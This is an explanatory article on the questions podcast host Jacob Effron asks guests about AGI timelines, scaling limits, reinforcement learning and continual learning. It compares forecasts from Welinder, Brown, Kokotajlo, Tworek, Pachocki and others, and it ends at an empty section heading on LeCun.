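# Jacob Effron's questions to podcast guests about AGI timelines and AI progress

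## The podcast, its host and the questions he repeats

Jacob Effron is an investor at the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures and the host of *Unsupervised Learning*, a podcast on which he has interviewed AI researchers and company founders since February 2023. He repeats a few questions across episodes. He asks when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work), or AGI, will arrive and how anyone would recognise it. He asks whether the usual way of improving models, by making them larger and using more data and computing power, is reaching its limits. He also asks how fast models will improve, and what people in the field overrate or underrate. His guests' answers, given over almost four years, form an informal record of what people close to the technology expected and when they expected it.

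Effron came to AI from business. According to his Redpoint profile, *Jacob Effron*, he has degrees in economics and history and in business administration, and he worked at McKinsey, at Off Grid Electric and in product at Flatiron Health before joining the firm in 2020. *Announcing Jacob Effron's Promotion to Managing Director* (Raney, Geidt and colleagues, 2025) lists his investments and his two podcasts, this one and *Vital Signs*, which covers healthcare. Effron called the show a "nights-and-weekends project" next to his day job in the sign-off to an April 2026 episode, according to The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*.

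The trailer for Redpoint's podcast *Unsupervised Learning* came out on 16 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT. The first interview followed six days later, with Clem Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Redpoint partners Jacob Effron, Patrick Chase, Erica Brescia and Jason Warner shared the hosting at first, and Jordan Segall had joined them by the summer. In mid-2024 Redpoint's description of the podcast still gave four partners equal billing, but the title has since become *Unsupervised Learning with Jacob Effron*. The podcast had 106 episodes in mid-November 2026. The newest, from 5 November, was number 97 because the trailer, bonus episodes and specials have no number.

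The guests changed more than the format did. Going by the episode list in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of Unsupervised Learning*, 16 of the 23 numbered episodes of 2023 had a founder or chief executive as guest, most of them from young companies selling AI tools or applications. Researchers from the leading labs began appearing in larger numbers at the end of 2024. Noam Brown of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had until recently been OpenAI's chief research officer, both appeared that December, and Noam Shazeer and Jack Rae of Google followed in March 2025. These appearances peaked in the spring of 2026, when Redpoint released interviews within two months with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist; Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme; and Lukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly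 all current language models. The shift did not last, as all four episodes of October and early November 2026 featured people who run AI companies.

### What an episode contains

A typical episode is a 45- to 75-minute conversation with one or two guests. Effron opens with the guest's latest release or most quotable claim, works through technical and business topics, and finishes with what he calls the quickfire round. He told Pachocki it was for "the overly broad questions I couldn't fit anywhere else". The round took under two minutes with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, in February 2025, but about a quarter of an hour with Yash Patil of the start-up Applied Compute in October 2026. From late 2023 to late 2024, many episodes also had a debrief, in which Effron and a colleague discussed the interview after the guest had left.

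Effron also puts the same questions to people outside the labs in two other formats. One is a recurring round-up with Ari Morcos, who runs the data company Datology AI, and Rob Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures. The June 2026 instalment, Unsupervised Learning's *AI Vibe Check*, followed up on one from six months earlier and ended with its own quickfire round. The other is an occasional joint episode with Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers run by Shawn Wang, known as swyx, and Alessio Fanelli. The first joint episode came out in March 2025, and the second, Latent Space's *AIE Europe Debrief + Agent Labs Thesis* (2026), came out a year later.

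### The questions in his words

The table gives Effron's wording on each recurring subject. The 2026 examples come from the Pachocki transcript, which its editors tidied for readability, so a few words may differ from the recording. The 2025 examples come from the unedited transcript of the first joint episode.

| Subject | What Effron asked | Guest and date |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | "how are you feeling about those timelines?" (OpenAI's targets of a system with an intern's research ability by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028) | Pachocki, 9 April 2026 |
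| What would count | "How do you know when you've reached that milestone?" | Pachocki, 9 April 2026 |
| Limits of scaling | Is "the single best path to get there" still more pre-training and reinforcement learning? | Pachocki, 9 April 2026 |
| Progress beyond maths and code | "Are we going to see similar improvements in those fields" (medicine, law, finance) | Pachocki, 9 April 2026 |
| Continual learning | "What's your take on that whole movement?" | Pachocki, 9 April 2026 |
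| Pace | "What do you think will change in their lives" (software developers, over three to six months) | Pachocki, 9 April 2026 |
| Surprises and changes of mind | "what surprised you the most?" | swyx and Fanelli, 28 March 2025 |
| | "one thing you've changed your mind on in the AI world" | Pachocki, 9 April 2026 |
| Hype | "overhyped or under hyped in the AI world right now" | swyx and Fanelli, 28 March 2025 |

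Effron raised timelines twice in the Pachocki interview. He opened with OpenAI's research targets and returned to the subject in the quickfire round, where he joked that he would not be "a shameless podcaster if I didn't ask a top researcher for timelines" and asked about robotics. In the 2025 joint episode, he also recalled asking Shazeer whether AI needed a further algorithmic breakthrough after the current methods. He was recalling the question about a week later, so this is weaker evidence than the question itself.

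The published show notes for 2023 and 2024 give chapter titles, which someone wrote afterwards. These titles show that AGI was a topic from the start, since the notes for the third episode, a March 2023 interview with Illia Polosukhin of the blockchain company NEAR, include a chapter on his views of it. But they don't show how Effron phrased his questions, or even whether he was the one asking. Warner co-hosted that episode, and Toews was guest host three months later when Peter Welinder, then OpenAI's head of product, discussed when superintelligence would come. The list of co-hosts under each episode doesn't help, because Redpoint pasted much the same list under nearly every one. Four names are listed under the Pachocki interview, though Effron asked every question in it.

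Effron asks no questions in some episodes. Brescia and Segall interviewed Matt Welsh of the start-up Fixie in April 2023 and Andriy Mulyar of Nomic AI that September, and AGI came up both times. Logan Bartlett, another Redpoint investor, interviewed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, for his own show, and both talked about AGI at length. Redpoint republished the Amodei interview on Effron's feed in October 2023 and the Altman interview in May 2024, so they are easy to mistake for Effron's own. Effron's contribution to the Altman episode was the debrief with Chase at the end. Redpoint also republished Bartlett's interview with Marc Benioff of Salesforce on the feed in January 2025.

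### Technical terms behind the answers

Most guests assume listeners know a few terms. The first stage of training a language model is *pre-training*. The model receives a very large amount of text and, at each point, computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The training software compares those probabilities with what actually comes next and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right continuation slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so a lab can use about as much as it can gather and pay to process. *Scaling* means pre-training with more computing power, more data or a bigger model.

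*Reinforcement learning* (RL) usually comes later. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to high scores more likely. The training therefore depends on the grader. Solving a maths problem with a known answer is a *verifiable task*, as is writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, because software can check thousands of attempts without human review. Software can't check a legal strategy or a treatment plan that way, at least not cheaply. According to Redpoint's notes on his episode, Patil compared RL to a machine for climbing hills and thought the hardest part was defining the hill.

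Pachocki added that a task can be fully verifiable at the end and still give little guidance along the way. Someone with a year to prove a theorem knows what success looks like but has little to indicate what to do on the first day. He therefore thinks the problems of long tasks and hard-to-grade tasks are largely the same, and a guest who is optimistic about one will tend to be optimistic about the other.

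*Test-time compute* is the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer, rather than during training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, the subject of the Brown interview, write out long intermediate working before they reply. More working tends to help on hard problems, but the user pays for it with every question. Once models could improve this way, a guest asked "is scaling over?" could answer that pre-training had flattened out while RL and test-time compute still had plenty of room.

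The term whose meaning varies most is *continual learning*, a model's ability to go on learning from experience after its training has ended. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed. It can learn from the instructions and examples it is given, which researchers call in-context learning, but that knowledge disappears with the conversation unless other software stores it. Pachocki counted in-context learning as continual learning, and so regarded the whole line of GPT models as work on the problem. Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models and then left the company, used a more demanding definition in his own interview with Effron. According to Redpoint's notes on that interview, he meant models that update themselves after they fail. Two guests can therefore disagree about whether continual learning is missing when they mostly disagree about what the term means.

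Another term that comes up often is *scaffolding*, or a harness, the set of prompts, tools and code that developers build around a model so that it can finish a job. A product can get much better because of its scaffolding while the model underneath stays the same, which makes it harder to say how fast models are improving.

### Who is asking, and who is answering

Effron has a financial stake in AI. He led Redpoint's investments in Abridge, which makes AI software for healthcare, in Legora, which makes it for law firms, and in the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Legora's chief executive has been a guest twice, and Effron sits on Legora's board, according to The Org's *Jacob Effron*. The show's description lists the French model developer Mistral among Redpoint's investments, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was a guest in March 2024. Redpoint also invested in Fixie,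 Modal and Serval, and the chief executives of Modal and Serval were guests in 2026. Warner, the early co-host, left to found Poolside, a start-up that aims to build AGI, and Effron invested in it.

Redpoint publishes these investments, and recent show notes list some of them under each episode, but listeners can still miss the connection during a conversation. Effron mentioned Physical Intelligence to Pachocki as an example of a specialist company that might lead in robotics, and later asked him when robotics would have its breakthrough. In neither exchange did he mention that his firm owned a stake in Physical Intelligence.

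It is hard to say how such interests would bias an investor in AI applications, who gains when models improve but loses if the labs' models become good enough to replace the applications. The guests' interests are clearer, and they differ. A researcher at a big lab has colleagues, a product and usually shares that depend on the current methods continuing to work. Someone who has just left to start a company needs investors to believe that those methods will fall short. LeCun told Effron that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence while he was building a company, AMI Labs, on a different approach. He had held that view for years before the company existed, so his interest doesn't refute his argument. Such interests are a reason to give more weight to guests' checkable predictions than to their apparent confidence.

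A small minority of guests are academics, such as Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Percy Liang of Stanford, who also co-founded the AI company Together AI. The guests are people whom Effron and his colleagues wanted to talk to and who agreed to come, so a count of their opinions would not be a poll of the field. Comparing years is also risky. If the guests of 2026 expected AGI sooner than those of 2023, the cause might be new evidence, or it might be that more guests were lab scientists and fewer were start-up founders. Repeat guests are more useful for comparing years. Morcos and Toews have come back every few months since 2025, and Erik Bernhardsson of Modal returned in October 2026 after three years.

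Effron's phrasing also shapes the answers he gets. He often describes a mood in the industry and asks the guest to react to it. He told Pachocki that RL as practised looked like an older kind of machine learning, in which researchers tackle one task at a time, and asked, "Would you agree with that characterization?" Pachocki conceded some added complexity but defended the simple, scalable methods. A guest asked an open question about RL might never have raised the point.

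## When AGI will arrive and what would count as AGI

In a June 2023 conversation, Peter Welinder, then OpenAI's head of product and partnerships, saw a chance of something like AGI before 2030. He expected the first signs of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, around 2030. But he also thought the first AGI might cost too much to run, and that it could take another five to ten years to make economic sense. A listener could reasonably have picked either 2029 or 2040 as the year AI could take over a job.

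Welinder used a version of OpenAI's definition. According to TubeGraph, a site with machine-made summaries of the episodes, he described AGI as autonomous systems that can do economically valuable work at the level of humans. OpenAI's charter is stricter and requires systems to outperform people at most such work. An advantage of Welinder's version is that employers and customers would eventually find out whether a system met it. But it doesn't specify how much of the world's paid work a system must be able to do, or whether a system counts if it costs more than the person it replaces.

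He based the date mostly on his sense of how the field was moving. For much of his 15 years in it, the path to AGI had seemed uncertain, but now things were moving in an "almost like automatic fashion". He added that a chip shortage or something unforeseen could cause delays. His answer is honest but gives listeners nothing specific to watch for. The show's notes also mix up AGI and superintelligence. The summary in Unsupervised Learning's *Open AI VP of Product Peter Welinder on OpenAI's Strategy* mentions "when we'll reach AGI", while the matching chapter title is about superintelligence.

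### What changed Noam Brown's mind

Noam Brown gave a more specific answer in December 2024. In late 2021 he had told Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, that AGI was more than a decade away. Brown was known for programs that play poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy. Such programs can become much stronger with more time to compute each move, but language models had no general way to use extra time. They improved with pre-training, yet still made illegal moves at tic-tac-toe. Brown thought it would take at least ten years to find a general method for using test-time compute. To Brown's surprise, Sutskever agreed that pre-training alone would not be enough and was already interested in test-time compute.

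It took two or three years. According to TubeGraph's summary of the interview, part of the change came from work on the game Diplomacy. Brown had been extending methods from one game to the next, but in Diplomacy they got no further than human level. He decided to start instead with a language model that could already handle almost any subject and look for a way to let it think longer. Around October 2023, researchers at OpenAI saw that a model with more time to think began to try different strategies, break problems into steps and correct its own mistakes. That work led to o1. By the time of the interview, Brown believed the remaining research problems would be no harder than those already solved.

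This is better evidence than Welinder's sense of momentum, because Brown named an obstacle in advance and it was then overcome. The last step of his argument is the weak one, because it relies on his ranking of the remaining problems. He overestimated the difficulty of a problem in his own speciality by a factor of at least three, so that ranking should carry a wide margin of error.

Brown also said he would rather stop using the term AGI. He expected AI to lag behind people at physical work for a long time, and preferred to talk about AI that makes people more productive. Including physical work in the definition can change a forecast for AGI by years. In April 2026 Pachocki was optimistic about robots but expected them to take longer than "virtual AI", according to The Transcript Desk.

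### AI 2027 and its later dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen came on the show in May 2025, the month after they and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might reach superintelligence within a few years. In the scenario, progress accelerates mainly because AI systems become able to do AI research, so each generation helps build the next.

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo in September 2025 for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, put his median at 2029, up from 2027 when the scenario came out. The median is the year by which he thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. He also gave a 10–20% chance that progress would hit a long plateau. Rodriguez's write-up attaches 2029 to superintelligence in one place and to AGI in another. This matters less for Kokotajlo than for people who expect slower progress and would need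 two dates, because he expects automated research to turn AGI into superintelligence quickly.

Kokotajlo gave three reasons for the change. The first was a better forecasting model, and the other two came from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR had found that models could usually complete coding tasks that would take a person roughly an hour, and that this length was doubling about every six months. If the trend continued, models would handle month-long tasks within a few years, which he thought would probably mean real automation of AI research.

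METR had also timed experienced programmers with and without AI assistants. The assistants slowed them down, although the programmers believed they were working faster. Kokotajlo noted that this was a hard test for AI, because the codebases were large and established and the programmers had little practice with the tools. The result still relieved him. He reasoned that if models that can do one-hour tasks already sped up research by 25%, models that can do month-long tasks would speed it up far more, but if the present effect is close to zero, there is more time.

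The trend has since been faster than the one he used. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that task length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. Doubling every six months from one hour in March 2025 would have given about ten hours by then. If a month of work is roughly 170 hours, the faster trend reaches that length in the autumn of 2027 and the slower one about a year later. This weakens one of the reasons for postponing the original forecast, but it doesn't restore the forecast, because METR changed its tasks in between and the trend may not continue.

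### The case for a decade

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's self-driving work, gave a much longer estimate in October 2025. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he argued that AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, still lacked continual learning and a good grasp of images and other media. He had learned at Tesla how long it takes to turn an impressive demonstration into a reliable product. He also expected economic growth to continue at roughly 2% a year through the arrival of AGI, as it has for the past two and a half centuries, whereas Kokotajlo expects a robot economy within months of superintelligence.

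Effron discussed Karpathy's view that month with his regular guests Ari Morcos and Rob Toews. In Redpoint's notes, Karpathy puts AGI "at least" a decade away, which is firmer than the title of his own interview. Morcos and Toews thought the gloomier accounts of AI had gone too far, though they accepted that there was hype and too much spending on data centres. Later that autumn Dianne Na Penn, who leads product work at Anthropic, told Effron that transformative AI able to work for long stretches was closer than most people think. She thought the main obstacle to useful agents was now product design rather than the models. Her view only partly contradicts Karpathy's, because an agent can be very useful for years before it meets his standard for AGI.

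### Missing, or already here

Jerry Tworek had led work on o1 and o3, the models that had made Brown optimistic. In January 2026 he told Effron why he had left OpenAI. A user whose model is stuck can paste in the error message, rephrase the request or offer encouragement, but the model has no good way to update what it knows after a failed attempt. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* quotes him on models that can't work through difficulties and get themselves unstuck: "I don't think I would call it AGI".

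According to Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), Tworek had changed his mind and come to see continual learning as necessary for AGI. He said it is hard because training a large model is fragile, and engineers work constantly to stop it from going wrong. A model that kept changing after its release would need a much sturdier way of learning, closer to that of people, who rarely become incoherent after hearing something new. Tworek suspected that only a few labs could afford the research, and they were busy with methods that already worked.

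Unsupervised Learning's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher On Why He Left, His Honest AGI Timeline* (2026) gives a timeline of two to three years for robotics, but for AGI it gives only a condition. This makes the guest's answer hard to compare with Welinder's or Kokotajlo's, but a condition has an advantage over a date because a researcher could test a model for it immediately.

Four months later, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind took nearly the opposite position. He thought AGI might already exist in a meaningful sense, although people keep moving the goalposts, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*. Tworek partly agreed about the goalposts. He called definitions of AGI personal, and accepted that a model that solves olympiad problems and proves new theorems would meet some of them. But there can be a good reason to change the test.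 People once assumed that anything able to prove a new theorem could also recover from an ordinary setback at work, and if a model can do only the first, the old test measured less than they thought.

The two also differ on memory. Tworek wants the model itself to change after a failure. Vinyals thinks it is more practical to keep memories outside the model, in something like a file system, because a company that serves huge numbers of people can't easily build each person's history into the weights. If external memory is enough, engineering improvements could supply the ability Tworek finds missing; otherwise it needs a research breakthrough of uncertain date. The guests of autumn 2026 were closer to Tworek. Yash Patil of Applied Compute said in October that continual learning was still blocked because nobody knew how to train a model efficiently from rare and scattered signs of success.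 In November Diogo Almeida, who co-wrote OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and now runs a start-up, told Effron that "true AI agency" was two gigantic breakthroughs away, according to Redpoint.

### The research intern milestone

By then many guests were forecasting something narrower than AGI. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had talked about AI coworkers in May 2025. Effron pursued one milestone most closely, OpenAI's AI research intern, which was due by September 2026. A fully automated AI researcher was to follow by March 2028.

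Pachocki told him in April 2026 that the intern differs from the automated researcher in how long it can work on its own and how precisely someone has to specify its task. An intern could carry out a particular idea for improving a model or a request to run an evaluation differently. An automated researcher could start from an instruction as vague as "Go solve alignment", and Pachocki did not expect that in 2026. He thought OpenAI had the pieces for the intern and mostly had to put them together. As evidence, he said that staff now used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for most of their programming, and that the models had made progress on research-level mathematics and in physics.

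The edited transcript makes Pachocki sound more certain than he was. In it, he calls the growth of coding tools "a clear signal that we are on track". In the unedited version, which Chiang prints in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, he took it as a signal that "something here is on track".

In June, Lukasz Kaiser, who had worked at OpenAI, discussed how close the intern was. According to Redpoint's notes, using Codex every day had made him ten times as productive in his own research. He nevertheless doubted that transformers could generalise as people do. Five months later, Almeida estimated the speed-up from coding agents at 20 to 40%. The two men may have had different kinds of work in mind, but one would also expect a gap that wide if people are bad at judging their own speed, as METR's programmers were.

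OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met the intern goal in the month it had set. This is among the few forecasts discussed by guests on the show that have come due, and by OpenAI's account it was right. But OpenAI both set the goal and judged the result. Pachocki's two measures are matters of degree, and he did not tell Effron how many hours of independent work would be enough or how vague an instruction the system had to handle.

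*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published two months later (November 2026), gives a better idea of what the intern can do. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. METR's 27-hour figure is the length of task at which a model succeeds about half the time. On real research at OpenAI, the agents succeed slightly less than half the time on tasks of only two to four hours. Unlike much of a researcher's work, METR's tasks have answers that software can check.

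### AI that improves itself

The step after an automated researcher is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps to build more powerful successors with little human guidance. Effron discussed it with Morcos and Toews in June 2026. They ended their round-up by predicting that it was closer than it had been six months earlier, but would come more slowly than stories of a sudden take-off suggest. The prediction is plausible, but so loosely worded that almost any outcome would fit it. The March 2028 target would be much easier to prove wrong because it has a date.

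Some lab leaders were using grander language by then. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Axios also reported in August that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement and that humans still chose the research goals. This resembles Pachocki's distinction between an intern, who needs a specific task, and a researcher, who can work out what to do from a broad aim.

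### One system, four criteria

OpenAI's own research agents, as they stood in October 2026, make a good test case because OpenAI published how often they succeed.

| Criterion | Question to ask of the agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Welinder (2023) | Can they do economically valuable work on their own at a human level? | For some tasks, but not across a researcher's job |
| Tworek (2026) | When an attempt fails, can they learn from it and get themselves unstuck? | No |
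| Pachocki (2026), research intern | Can they carry out a specific technical idea with little supervision? | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Pachocki (2026), automated researcher | Can they start from a broad goal and decide what to do? | No |

Welinder's criterion is about output, so whether a system meets it depends on the task. A 79% success rate at watching training runs may be high enough for a model to take over that duty, but a 25% success rate at writing serving code is too low. Someone who counts a system as AGI once it does a large amount of valuable work could already say that AGI has arrived. Pachocki came close to saying so in April, when he described OpenAI as "essentially starting to deploy AGI", by which he meant models that can transform the economy without being as smart as people in every way.

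Tworek's criterion concerns the other 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. He asks for a model to get unstuck and for a lasting change in what it knows. An agent that reads the error message, retries and later succeeds might meet the first requirement on a generous reading, but not the second, because a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed.

Pachocki's intern standard is the easiest of these to meet, because a person still supplies the idea and judges the result. The agents can meet it without learning from their failures or matching a human researcher at the whole job.

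AI could progress further and still meet one criterion without the other. If the success rate on those tasks rose from 46% to 95% while the weights stayed fixed after training, Welinder's criterion would be much closer to being met, but Tworek's would still be unmet. A model that learned from every mistake might meet Tworek's criterion first, even if it were still too slow and expensive for anyone to hire.

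## Whether scaling is reaching its limits

The show's first discussions of scaling limits were about model size. In March 2023 Matei Zaharia, who co-founded the data company Databricks, discussed how many parameters are too many. A model with more parameters usually performs better but costs more to run. Two months later Mike Conover, a Databricks engineer, talked about Dolly, an open model that Databricks had tuned on examples from its own employees, according to My Podcast Data. For a business in 2023, the practical issue was how big a model it needed to pay for. By the end of 2024 guests were arguing about whether bigger models were still worth building.

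### Brown's cost argument

In December 2024, Noam Brown thought pre-training still worked, and his main point in Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI Researcher Noam Brown Unpacks the Full Release of o1* (2024) was that economic constraints would limit it. According to TubeGraph, he said that more money and data would keep producing better models, but that each step up costs about ten times as much as the one before. Training GPT-2 cost thousands of dollars, and the leading models of 2024 cost up to hundreds of millions. The next steps would cost billions and then tens of billions, until no company could justify the expense, a limit he called a "soft wall".

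Test-time compute was much further from its own limit:

| | Cost in 2024 | Where Brown put the limit | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pre-training run | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Trillions of dollars | About 10,000 times (four factors of ten) |
| One query | About one cent | A million dollars or more, for an important problem | About 100 million times (eight factors of ten) |

Brown had already seen the limits of scale in poker. In *RL for LLMs* (2026), his slides for a Stanford course, he recalls that the yearly competition between research labs' poker programs became a contest of scale. His team's program still lost to four top professionals in 2015, by 9.1 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands.

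The argument is based on factors of ten in spending, which are not the same as factors of ten in ability. If ten times more thinking helps less than ten times more training, eight factors of ten in thinking may be worth less than four in training. A lab also pays for a training run once and spreads the cost over all its users, while someone has to pay for long thinking on every query. A drug company might spend a million dollars on one answer, but hardly anyone would spend that much on the questions people usually ask ChatGPT.

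Brown's calculation also leaves out time. If a one-cent answer takes five seconds, a single chain of reasoning 100 million times as long would take about 16 years. To avoid that wait, the model would have to make many attempts in parallel, and something would then have to pick out the right one. A proof checker can do that in mathematics. In most other fields, checkers make mistakes, and more attempts produce more wrong answers that they accept. Arvind Narayanan discussed such imperfect checkers on the show the following month.

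Falling prices strengthen Brown's case. Tri Dao, chief scientist of Together AI, told Effron in 2025 that the cost of running models had fallen a hundredfold since ChatGPT's launch, and he expected another tenfold drop, according to Redpoint. If he is right, a million dollars would buy far more test-time compute than when Brown made his estimate. By 2026 Brown was arguing, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that a single benchmark score is misleading because results depend so much on test-time compute. He wants evaluators to publish curves of performance against computing power instead.

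### Whether pre-training had stalled

In an episode released twelve days after Brown's, Effron asked Bob McGrew about the supposed wall. McGrew's explanation was about time more than money. In the machine-translated transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Former OpenAI Chief Scientist* (2024), he says that each new GPT generation took about 100 times more effective compute (raw computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms). Better algorithms might contribute a factor of 1.5 to 3. The rest has to come from new data centres, which take years to build. Outsiders had seen GPT-4 arrive a few months after ChatGPT and expected that pace to continue.

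Later figures fit this account. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the AI computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes five years, or a little under four if algorithmic improvements contribute a factor of three.

McGrew thought o1 was already a new generation of model. He said it represented 100 times the compute of GPT-4 by various measures, and that people missed this because OpenAI hadn't named it GPT-5. He also liked test-time compute because it could improve without new data centres. This is true for a single long answer, but less so when millions of people want long answers at once. According to Redpoint, Ari Morcos told Effron in June 2026 that a shortage of computing power might push labs to suspend their APIs, which let other companies' software use their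 models.

Ilya Sutskever had a different reason for doubt, which building more data centres would not address. Bell recounts in *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It* that Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pre-training as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet and it isn't growing. Noam Shazeer and Jack Rae discussed his remarks on the show in March 2025. Unsupervised Learning's *Google Researchers Noam Shazeer and Jack Rae on Scaling Test-time Compute* mentions their reactions to him in its title and gives more than 12 minutes to test-time compute and data efficiency. Both are ways to work around a shortage of text, since a lab can use its computing power on answers instead or try to learn more from each page. Rae was already working on test-time compute as one of the leads of Flash Thinking, Google's reasoning model.

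In April 2025 Aidan Gomez, who co-invented the transformer and runs the model company Cohere, said scaling was already showing limits. Cohere has much less to spend on training than OpenAI or Google, so it would benefit if making models larger stopped improving them. McGrew had no such interest, but his view was shifting too, and by June he expected reasoning to define 2025 while pre-training hit diminishing returns, according to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He was conceding more than a temporary slowdown that would end when the next data centre opened, because diminishing returns mean that data centre would improve models less than the last one did.

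*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. An increase of that size separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, and McGrew called it a generation.

### The plateau debate of late 2025

Effron discussed this question three times that autumn with Morcos and Rob Toews. In September they discussed whether progress was slowing or had only moved from pre-training to reinforcement learning. In October they asked whether further gains would come from enormous amounts of computing power or from efficiency, through better data, new model designs and better post-training. Morcos sells data curation, so he has a commercial reason to favour better data. In December they asked whether models had reached a plateau, or whether people were watching language models too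 closely and missing advances in other kinds of AI.

In December, they said that the bottleneck in research was computing power rather than ideas, but also that unlimited capital might hold back innovation at the labs. These claims seem to conflict, since money should ease a shortage of computing power. They can both be true if a rich lab puts its extra computing power into the method it already trusts, while people with untested ideas still go without. Jakub Pachocki's account of OpenAI four months later supports this. According to The Transcript Desk, he said that OpenAI reserves a large share of its computing power for the most scalable methods, even when spreading it around would speed up many smaller projects.

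Morcos and Toews also argued that RL works only in a narrow "Goldilocks zone". That is plausible because RL learns from differences between better and worse attempts. If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries and makes 64 attempts at each task, all 64 will fail on about 94% of tasks, leaving no success to reinforce. A task the model always gets right provides no basis for favoring some attempts over others. A lab therefore needs tasks that its model sometimes gets right, and harder ones each time the model improves.

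People in this debate often judged progress by impressions or by benchmarks that labs could game. Edwin Chen, who runs the data company Surge AI, told Effron around the same time that one leading lab's models had got worse for six to 12 months without anyone knowing. Surge sells evaluation as well as data, so it benefits from this story. But if a lab can miss such a long decline in its own models, an outsider's sense of a plateau over one autumn is weak evidence.

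### How far reinforcement learning reaches

A month later, Jerry Tworek raised an objection that would apply even if scaling never plateaued. According to Stellar Moments, he thought pre-training and RL could keep improving a model almost without limit at whatever the lab trained it to do, but he doubted that the gains extended much beyond that. Every quarter, labs find out what their last model was bad at, collect data on it and train again. Users see a model that is better at everything they try, though the lab may have trained it for each improvement separately.

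RL improves a model on an untrained task only to the extent that the task uses steps that earned rewards in training. Many important tasks also provide little feedback for RL. A novelist may wait years to learn whether a book has succeeded, and a founder may need five to ten years to find out which early decisions were good. Tworek allowed that RL might still be young and that broader ability might appear with more scale, but he leaned towards thinking that broader ability needs something new.

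Oriol Vinyals agreed in May that RL for language models is short of data, unlike RL for games. A Go program can play against itself forever, and the rules determine who won, whereas someone has to build each new task and grader for a language model. But he also said that training on narrow subjects such as maths and code generalises surprisingly well. He may have been comparing this transfer with what researchers expected, while Tworek was comparing it with how well people generalise.

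Pachocki was the most optimistic about extending RL to medicine, law and finance. He wants to teach models to judge partial progress. A model pre-trained on a great deal of good work has some sense of what a promising unfinished draft looks like, and that sense can partly replace grading that would otherwise come only at the end. He thought this alone would let models handle longer tasks over time, even if labs weren't expanding RL much. The risk is that a model with poor judgement will approve its own mistakes. Pachocki reported "very encouraging signs" from RL in these broader fields but gave no figures.

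Pachocki's best example came from mathematics. In the First Proof challenge, mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists released unpublished problems from their own work. A model that OpenAI was still training solved some of them, including one from the field of Pachocki's doctorate. He had seen it produce ideas in about an hour that he would have been proud to have in a week or two. This is good evidence against the claim that models only repeat what they have read. It is weaker evidence against Tworek's argument, because the new problems came from a subject that OpenAI had used as its main guide for improving reasoning models.

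Pachocki and Tworek's dispute over continual learning is about where a model should store what it learns. Tworek wants the weights to change, while Pachocki counts in-context learning as continual learning. Pachocki told Effron that he was "a little confused" by the new labs forming around the subject. He saw RL as a way to make models learn from context more efficiently. He advised most companies to give a model good examples and instructions rather than build their own RL systems, since a model needs less data to learn that way.

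The main question is whether notes can convey skills as well as facts. A new employee with a perfect diary of the previous year's work would know which client hates phone calls, but might still lack the judgement that the diary's author gained by doing the work. If a model can acquire that judgement by reading the diary, scaling current methods would help. Otherwise, labs have to find a way past the fragile training that Tworek described.

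Lukasz Kaiser's doubts, in June, started with a more basic problem, the amount of data transformers need. A language model is trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, yet it still generalises less reliably in some ways. Sutskever's warning that there is only one internet therefore applies only to models that learn as inefficiently as today's, since a model that learned as much from each page as people do would have plenty of text left to use. Kaiser discussed what might replace the transformer, but he was not pessimistic about the present design, which he used every day for his own research.

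### LeCun's objection

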